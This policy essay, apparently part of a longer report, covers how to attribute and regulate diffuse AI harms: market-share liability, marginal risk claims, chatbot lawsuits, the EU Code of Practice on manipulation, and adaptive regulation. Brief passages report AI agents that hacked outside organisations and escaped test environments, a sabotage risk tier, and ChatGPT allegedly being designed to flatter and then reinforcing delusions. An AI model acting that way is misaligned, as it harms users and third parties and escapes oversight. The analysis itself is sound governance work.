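Courts have had to divide responsibility among companies when a victim can't tell whose product caused an injury. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could establish which company's product her mother had taken.

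The court ruled that Sindell could sue if she brought in the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a portion of any damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the product that injured her. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after she was born. The court reasoned that each company would pay for roughly as much harm as its own product had caused. Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even if it very likely had no part in the plaintiff's injury.

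Market-share liability depends on the products being interchangeable, and chatbots aren't. Suppose one company has 50% of users and harms one in 10,000 of them, while another has 10% of users and harms one in 1,000. The smaller company harms twice as many people but would pay only a fifth as much. A court could adjust for the rate of harm, but it would need comparable tests of every model, including versions that companies have since replaced.

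The appeal in Sindell was also about who had made the drug, and the court assumed that DES had injured the plaintiff. AI companies would dispute whether AI had injured anyone. Courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In the first example above, only six of the 36 anxious users would have been well without a chatbot, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one user's anxiety is about one in six. To meet that standard on statistics alone, a plaintiff would need a relative risk above 2, and the relative risks for diffuse harms are likely to be much lower.

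Several companies may also contribute to a single product. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes different companies supplying the training data, training the base model, adapting it and offering it to the public. A victim would struggle to prove each company's share of the responsibility. The paper suggests several precedents for compensating victims, including a tax on every dose of vaccine and an insurance fund that all nuclear operators pay into. A levy on AI use could compensate people without identifying the model that harmed them. Somebody would still have to decide which harms qualify, and a flat levy would give no company a reason to be safer than its rivals.

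### Marginal risk

AI companies often ask only how much risk their own model adds. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it may judge the added risk "likely low" if, for example, other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found references to this kind of reasoning in the safety frameworks of at least six of the 13 companies that had published one. OpenAI, for example, says it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

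In the anxiety example, each of the five companies could truthfully say that withdrawing its chatbot would reduce cases by about 0.1%. Those five reductions add up to about 0.6%, but together the chatbots cause 5.7% of cases. Most of the harm is missing from the companies' figures because each company assumes that the other four chatbots would remain available.

The total risk can also grow while each increase looks small. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. If they did this every month for a year, the risk would more than triple (1.01^120 ≈ 3.3). A company could also get a large increase past its own rules by splitting it into several smaller releases. Comparing a new model with a world without modern AI would reveal the full increase, while comparing it with the riskiest models already available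 would not. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify which of these comparisons they use.

Whether a rival's weak safeguards make a company's own pointless depends on the harm. A terrorist needs only one model with weak safeguards, so a second may add little. Even this assumes that the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that all of these conditions hold.

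Each company that drops its safeguards adds to the harm from ordinary use, even if other companies have already dropped theirs. Suppose five companies have 100 million users each, and their safeguards limit serious harm to one user in 10,000, or 50,000 people in total. If one company drops its safeguards and its rate of harm doubles, the total rises to 60,000. If a second company does the same because the first one has, the total rises to 70,000.

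Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

### The case for marginal reasoning

Without a baseline, an assessor could blame a model for harm that people could already do with a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the risks of models that anyone can download. The assessor identifies the threat, then establishes the existing risk and defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties.

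Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, partly because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. But they judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because downloadable models had made such images much easier to produce and defences were weak. An assessor who looked only at total risk would have missed this difference and might have restricted the wrong models.

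The framework covers deliberate misuse. Kapoor and colleagues caution that it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or get companies to coordinate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also favours marginal analysis but warns that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later.

Marginal risk is the right measure when a company wants to know what its own decision would change. It can't be used to judge whether the total is acceptable, so a regulator who can restrict all five companies at once should look at the 5.7%. Companies could help by reporting both their added risk and the total, measured against a fixed date such as the end of 2022.

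In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do, arguing that keeping such a promise would let the most careless developers set the pace. It must instead acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. But the policy covers catastrophic risks, so it doesn't require such acknowledgements for most diffuse harms. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

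### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Harm to an individual is much easier to link to a model than harm to society, because a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

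Sindell could not identify the company that made the drug. People who sue over a chatbot can usually identify the company, but they still have to show that the conversation changed the outcome. A transcript in which ChatGPT supplies a method of self-harm is strong evidence that the chatbot contributed, but weaker evidence that the person would otherwise have been safe, since many people who discuss suicide with a chatbot were already in danger.

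The states are using consumer protection laws, so they can also argue about what OpenAI told the public. For example, Iowa's attorney general accuses the company of claiming that ChatGPT is safe even though the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Such cases can change products without anyone calculating an attributable fraction. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that in August Meta ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children. Those protections did not bind Meta's competitors.

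Juries may divide the blame in ways that leave victims without full compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), about a third of mock jurors put some blame in at least one scenario on the AI system itself, which can't pay damages. The paper proposes letting victims recover the full amount from any negligent company or user who contributed to the harm.

Lawsuits are also a poor guide to diffuse harm because people tend to sue over severe injuries with an obvious source. Someone who loses $20 to slightly slanted financial advice won't sue, and probably won't notice, so 100 million such losses might not lead to a single case.

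### Provenance marks and usage logs

A provenance mark is a hidden pattern or attached record that identifies the model that produced a text or picture. If a company's mark survives in half of the text its model writes, and researchers find it in 2% of online product reviews, the model probably wrote about 4% of them. But taking a screenshot removes an attached record, and rewording a text can weaken its hidden pattern. Companies that mark their output would also seem responsible for more AI-generated content than rivals that don't. Even a perfect mark shows only where a text came from, not who read it or whether it changed their mind.

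Usage logs record who asked what and how the model replied, so they come closer to showing influence, but they have large gaps. Developers of downloadable models normally can't see how people use them, and someone who consults three chatbots leaves a partial record with each. Logs also end with the conversation, so they rarely show whether the person followed the advice.

When a harm builds up over months, a single exchange may look harmless. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues for examining the whole sequence, including what the system repeats or leaves out and how the user changes. This requires keeping years of intimate conversations, which puts users' privacy at risk.

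Companies hold most of these records, and the people who need them as evidence usually don't have them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a common legal remedy, which is to presume a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company use its records to prove otherwise. For social harms, researchers could instead ask a random sample of people to share their logs from every chatbot they use and answer regular surveys. This would show which models people had used before their views or wellbeing changed. However, participants might be unusual, and the people with the most to hide would probably refuse to take part.

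## Harmful manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce their systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that companies must assess before releasing a model, and one of them, harmful manipulation, can be diffuse. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess some diffuse risks, but the Code covers the AI models themselves.

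The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's obligations in some other way, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and the other experts who wrote the chapter, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

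### What makes a risk systemic

Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model and their customers. The market impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

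The Code lists further features that count towards a risk being systemic, such as growing with a model's reach, developing quickly and being hard to reverse, but a risk doesn't need all of them. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, rule out most slow harms.

Manipulation does not fit the definition neatly, because it may not be specific to the most advanced models. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small open model with the right training was as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. The Code settles the question for its signatories by listing manipulation among the risks they must always assess.

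### What the wording covers

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's web edition of the official text, defines harmful manipulation in Appendix 1.4 as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets can be a large population or a few people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

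The emphasis on conversation is sensible, since a test that only shows people a written message would miss much of what a chatbot can do. Emphasising personalised targeting has less support, because personal data added less than half a point to the persuasive effect in the largest experiments.

The words "strategic" and "targeting" matter most for diffuse harm. They fit a government that uses a model for propaganda, or a company that secretly steers its users towards its own products. They fit less well when a chatbot agrees with whatever worries its users express, because nobody is strategically targeting anyone. A company might still have to assess that problem as a risk to public mental health, which is among the Code's examples of other possible systemic risks, but only if it first concluded that the risk was systemic.

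### From scenarios to a decision

For each risk, a company starts by writing scenarios of how the harm could happen. The Code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the company, provided they are "appropriate". This is a problem for manipulation, because a scenario such as "the model sways an election" is too vague to test.

At a March 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission's AI Office chairs, signatories discussed how to make manipulation scenarios more concrete. Transluce, the research organisation that simulated users in crisis, suggested sorting the scenarios by the context in which people are exposed. One scenario might cover a person who asks a chatbot how to invest, another a voter who meets an AI persona in a local forum, and a third a minister whose staff use AI to write briefings. Each needs different participants, a different comparison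 group and a different estimate of reach. Sorting them this way would also bring in some ordinary use, since the investor chose to consult the chatbot.

The Code then requires the company to test the model with "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which can include experiments with people, simulations and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour. The tests must be sound in themselves, for instance with large enough samples, and their results must be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. Persuasion experiments can meet the first standard with enough participants, but the second is much harder to meet because paid volunteers in a short experiment behave differently from people who have used a chatbot for a year.

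Next, the company models how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The Code's glossary defines "systemic risk modelling", often used interchangeably with "threat modelling", as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. For manipulation there may be very many pathways, and the harm may not depend on any one of them. Nobody can yet quantify this harm, but the company can give its estimate in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact.

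Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose it has decided that an effect of 5 points calls for stronger safeguards, and an experiment measures an effect of 4 points with a margin of error of 2. The true effect could be 6, so the company should act as though the model had reached 5. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

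### The blank tier

Companies decide what risk is acceptable by sorting models into risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds. For the four specified risks (manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), the Code requires measurable tiers defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the company's current model. Tiers may also include other information, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. For any other systemic risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

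Manipulation therefore falls under the stricter rule, although its harm depends heavily on how many people use a model and for how long. A company that identified job losses as a systemic risk, perhaps under the Code's heading of "economic security", could use the looser rule, even though tests such as GDPval already measure the relevant abilities.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies based mainly on the Code, shows how hard it is to write a tier for manipulation. The table summarises the tiers in the November 2025 version.

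| Risk | Example of a tier |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Solves, half the time, challenges that take a median expert 8 hours (a second tier uses 40 hours) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Gives non-experts guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control: automated AI research | Completes, half the time, projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
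| Loss of control: sabotage | Could undermine critical work inside an AI company; one sign is completing 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time |
| Harmful manipulation | "…" |

METR noted that someone should define a measurable tier for manipulation, and did not define one itself. It did list safeguards, such as not training a model to influence opinions secretly and watching for large-scale propaganda. But without a tier, a company can't tell when a model would need them.

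The tiers for the other risks rely on points of comparison that manipulation lacks. Cyberattacks and AI research can both be measured in hours of expert work. For weapons, METR compares a model's scores with those of models whose developers have already taken precautions. It leaves out nuclear weapons because AI can't overcome the difficulty of acquiring nuclear material. Leaving the manipulation tier blank in a draft doesn't prove that no tier is possible, and METR doesn't present the document as its own recommendation. Still, the August version also left it blank, and its example scenarios covered the other three risks but not manipulation.

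Capability alone is a poor basis for a tier because the number of people affected also depends on how many use the model. Suppose 10 million people discuss their savings with model A, and it changes the financial decisions of 6% of them, or 600,000 people. Model B changes the decisions of only 3%, but 100 million people discuss their savings with it, so it affects 3 million. A tier that starts at 5% would include model A and exclude model B, even though model B affects five times as many people.

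The Code allows a better tier. A company could set the capability requirement low, at 2%, and also require that the model is likely to change the decisions of at least a million people. Model B would reach this tier, but model A would not. The company would have to forecast its number of users, which is difficult for a new product but much easier for an update to a popular chatbot. A model could also reach the tier after release simply by becoming more popular.

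Companies must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far by any of them. For cyberattacks, they can extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks that models complete. Persuasiveness is harder to forecast because it rose by 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart.

Some companies now have a partial answer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes tiers for harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company frameworks lists qualitative thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and an "exploratory" one for manipulation, which is Google's term for its own threshold. Because Google hasn't published what result would reach that threshold, outsiders can't check whether it is measurable in the Code's sense. The AI Office is better placed to check because signatories must give it their unredacted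 frameworks.

### Reports and monitoring

Before releasing a model, a company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. In a persuasion experiment, five conversations would illustrate how the model argues, but readers would need the comparison with a control group to tell whether it changes minds. The public may see only a summary, and the Code requires companies to publish one only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

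The company must update the report if something seriously undermines the reasoning in it, such as a material change in how people use the model. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These updates suit manipulation better than a single test does, because a large increase in users could prompt a new assessment even if the model stayed the same.

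After release, companies have to gather information on a model's effects as well as its capabilities. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, analyzing logs in ways that preserve privacy, monitoring social media and supporting outside research. Outside research is probably the most useful of these for detecting manipulation, since users can't report influence they haven't noticed. Companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one that has already passed. Companies generally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

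The rules for reporting serious incidents are much less useful for diffuse harm. A company has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or an infringement of fundamental rights, and 10 days to report a death. The report must identify the victims, the start and end dates and the chain of events. If a model led a million people to make slightly worse decisions over two years, the company would have no incident to report.

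The AI Office is trying to make more use of real-world evidence. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Taskforce discussed using such evidence to complement pre-release tests. The Office also limited companies' use of marginal risk as an excuse, telling them that only exceptional circumstances could justify changing their safety measures because a competitor had released a dangerous model.

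### The dispute over the list

In March 2025, legislators who had worked on the Act objected that a draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights. Civil society groups also wanted the Code to cover election risks more specifically. The wording of the Act strongly supports their case, because it explicitly includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. If assessment is voluntary, a company also has little reason to look for extra risks, since assessing them costs money.

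The argument for a narrow list is based on the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older models can also discriminate against job applicants, so a rule aimed at a few new models would be a poor way to prevent such discrimination. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs said they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to enforce the obligations only for risks specific to frontier models. A short list also lets companies and the AI Office develop good tests for a few risks instead of writing vaguely about many.

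The final text is a compromise. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they look for systemic risks, and the Code's examples include democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power. But only the four specified risks are automatically treated as systemic. A campaign to deceive voters counts as manipulation, which is one of the four. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong registration deadline by mistake probably doesn't, so the company would have to identify that problem as a systemic risk itself.

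### The separate ban in Article 5

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

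The ban in Article 5 applies to products of any size. It could cover a small lender's chatbot that used false deadlines to frighten people into ruinous loans, even if the model behind it were years old. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and a company must assess a new frontier model under the Code even if the model has never manipulated anyone.

Article 5 is a weak tool against diffuse harm. A system can break the rule by its effect alone, whatever the intent, but a regulator would have to show that people would have decided differently without the manipulation. The same counterfactual makes it hard to attribute social harms to a model. Many small losses might also fail to count as significant harm, even if their total is large.

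### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk.

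The first major test of these powers concerns hacking rather than manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, still exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Regulators can start investigating a hack more easily than manipulation because a hack has a clear date and victim.

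For manipulation, the Office will have to rely much more on what companies report. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that companies still partly set their own criteria, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without dictating them. GovAI finds that even tests for biological risk are hard to compare, because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

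Differences in baselines alone could make companies' reports on manipulation impossible to compare. In Google's policy experiments, 46% of people who disagreed with Gemini switched sides, 15 percentage points more than among those who read one-sided cards. If only 5% would have switched after reading nothing, a company that used that baseline would report a gap of 41 points for the same model. The AI Office could avoid this problem by using its power to evaluate models and running the same experiment on each.

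## Monitoring and adjustable rules in place of thresholds set before release

Companies do their manipulation assessments for the EU mainly before they release a model, although the harm depends on what happens afterwards. A regulator can instead decide in advance what to measure after release, what result will trigger action and what that action will be. Policy researchers call this adaptive regulation. For this to work, the regulator also needs a source of data and a date for reviewing the rule.

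### A rule for entry-level hiring

The table applies this to young people who can't find a first job because employers use AI. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Hires of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to hires of the same age group elsewhere and to the pattern before the pandemic |
| Data source | Payroll companies' records and a government survey |
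| Trigger | A gap of at least 10% in both sources for four quarters in a row |
| Response | The government pays a quarter of the first year's wages for each new hire of that age in those occupations, until the gap stays below 5% for two quarters |
| Review | After two years, when the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it |

The subsidy starts at 10% and stops at 5% because a single cut-off would switch it on and off repeatedly if the gap stayed close to that level. The gap for young Americans is larger in one payroll company's records than in national surveys, so the choice of data could decide whether the subsidy starts.

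The subsidy would help young workers whatever caused the gap, so nobody has to prove first that AI was responsible. A tax on AI companies would be harder to justify without that proof. However, employers who expect the trigger to be met soon may delay hiring until the subsidy is available.

Agreeing on a response in advance saves time in a crisis. In the United States, expanding unemployment benefits for a severe downturn takes an act of Congress. After the 2008 financial crisis, expanded benefits lapsed at one point while unemployment was nearly 10%, according to the *UI Reform Plan Fact Sheet* (2024) from Senator Bennet's office.

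In October 2026, Senate Democrats proposed an automatic trigger that would allow unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). An earlier bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025), based its trigger on a state's average unemployment rate, adjusted for the season, so one unusual month would be less likely to set it off.

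But overall unemployment is a poor indicator for entry-level jobs. Suppose it stands at 4.5%, and people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the labour force. If AI put a further fifth of them out of work, overall unemployment would rise by only 1.6 points, to 6.1%. Those who gave up looking for work wouldn't be counted as unemployed.

AI companies have made similar proposals. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes set thresholds. The Decoder reports that this support would end once conditions stabilised. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. At 5%, the measures include training grants and incentives for firms to keep their workers. At 10%, the priority is more generous unemployment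 insurance. These unemployment levels could also miss a crisis confined to the young, but Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, and to invest in better statistics.

### Precedents in medicine and banking

Drug regulators have long combined tests before approval with monitoring afterwards, because trials are too small to reveal every side effect. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm, and officials look for patterns. In April 2021, US officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after more than 6.8 million doses had been given and six recipients had developed a rare type of blood clot. Officials could act quickly because the condition was so unusual that six cases stood out.

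It worked badly for the painkiller Vioxx, which US regulators approved in 1999. Vioxx made heart attacks more likely, but heart attacks are common among older people, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient had one. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller. Its maker, Merck, argued that the other drug must be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it.

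Diffuse harms from AI are more like the harm from Vioxx than the blood clots, because they make common problems such as anxiety or unemployment slightly more common, so incident reports alone will miss most of them. The US drug regulator has since built a system called Sentinel, which searches insurance and medical records and can compare people who took a drug with people who didn't. An AI version would have to link people's chatbot use to what later happened to them, while strongly protecting their privacy.

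Banking offers a precedent for rules that change with conditions. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Under international rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, regulators can require an extra buffer of this money when lending grows unusually fast and remove it in a downturn. As a guide, they use a formula based on how far credit, as a share of GDP, is above its trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises linearly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Banks normally get a year to meet an increase, but a cut takes effect at once.

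The Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 to help banks keep lending during the pandemic. The US Federal Reserve had never raised its own buffer above zero, so it had nothing to cut. The formula for setting the buffer is only a guide, and a regulator with that much discretion may never use the tool. A trigger for AI harms would be more dependable if the regulator had to act or publish its reasons for not acting.

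Regulators also run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive an imagined crisis. In 2009 US officials tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion between them, which helped restore confidence. But regulators can test for the wrong crisis or test the wrong banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested it, and the latest scenarios assumed falling rates.

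Public bodies could easily copy the stress test. Without predicting whether AI will triple the number of applications, a benefits office could work out how it would cope if that happened and arrange for extra staff.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest existing law to a monitoring system for diffuse harm. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, reduce them, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

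The law has been slow to produce evidence. The duties began to apply to the first companies in August 2023, but vetted researchers could not use the procedure for requesting internal data until October 2025. The Commission imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, that December, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It is the first chatbot to be designated under the Act, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The risks it must assess include harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' mental wellbeing, but the Commission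 does not list job losses.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no search. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system". If it does not have to, the rules could cover a question about a vaccine when ChatGPT searches for the answer, but not when it answers without searching.

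Access to data may be the most valuable part. Vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and check whether its safeguards work. Vermeulen and Lemoine cite the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which is using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to publish a record of the adverts in ChatGPT, which would help researchers spot commercial or political influence.

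### Other monitoring duties

The EU's Code of Practice already asks companies to gather information on a model's effects after release. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or financial damage from a single incident, so it does little to reveal harms that build up slowly.

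New American laws on jobs are more relevant. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs. California's governor signed one such law, SB 951, on 30 September. Employers there must already give notice of mass layoffs. Under the new law, the notice will have to include information on AI if automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

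These disclosures will be weak evidence on their own, because employers decide which cause to report. A company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism. The figures Giella cites from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas have the same problem. Employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 US job cuts by the end of November 2026, 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Some of that rise could come from a change in what employers say.

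Layoff notices also miss people who were never hired. A New York bill would partly fill this gap by requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects hiring (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Both houses passed it in June, but in late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

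These job laws supply data, but none of them sets a trigger or a response. A legislature would still have to decide what to do with the data.

### Resilience instead of limits on models

Some researchers would put most of the effort into preparing society for AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Society can make a harmful use harder (avoidance), stop the use from doing damage (defence) or limit the consequences of the damage (remedy).

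Against election manipulation, platforms could require proof that a person is behind each account, and public campaigns could teach voters to recognise fakes. As a last resort, a government could rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for various reasons. A remedy can sometimes cancel a loss completely. Bernardi and colleagues note that a worker who loses a job to AI is better off, at least financially, if the compensation exceeds what the job paid.

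Bernardi and colleagues argue mainly that limits on models will get harder to enforce. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, rules aimed at a few large developers will miss more and more small ones. People can also remove safeguards from downloadable models, and restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues still want limits on models, with adaptation as a complement.

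Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of AI catastrophes, so governments should favour measures that help however AI develops. Their examples include protecting the free press, early warning systems and a duty to report harmful incidents. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, because they think it would concentrate the market, allowing one flaw to spread through every product built on the same model. They also think it would fail suddenly if someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

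*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) concedes that restricting access might help in the short run, although open models are only months behind the best closed ones. It also concedes that governments have done little to build resilience. Building resilience requires many agencies and legislatures to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a company.

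Their case against nonproliferation is convincing for diffuse harms from ordinary use, since keeping a model away from a few dangerous people does not protect the billion who use a chatbot every week. But their case does not rule out regulating the chatbot itself. A review on Jotwell similarly argues that it does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and labour displacement.

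Diffuse harms may also weaken the institutions that resilience depends on, which is the central mechanism in Bales's polycrisis model. A forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, adds that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. If they then speed up, a society that planned to adapt along the way could run out of time.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a harm affects 10,000 people and doubles every six months. If researchers take a year to detect it, it will affect 40,000 people by then. If the government takes another year to respond, it will affect 160,000 when action starts, 16 times as many as at the beginning. In general, the harm grows by a factor of

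2^(total delay / doubling time)

A response agreed in advance shortens the delay. The table shows the difference it makes when detection takes a year either way.

| Time for the harm to double | Growth if the response takes a year | Growth if the response takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | 4.5 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| 32 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

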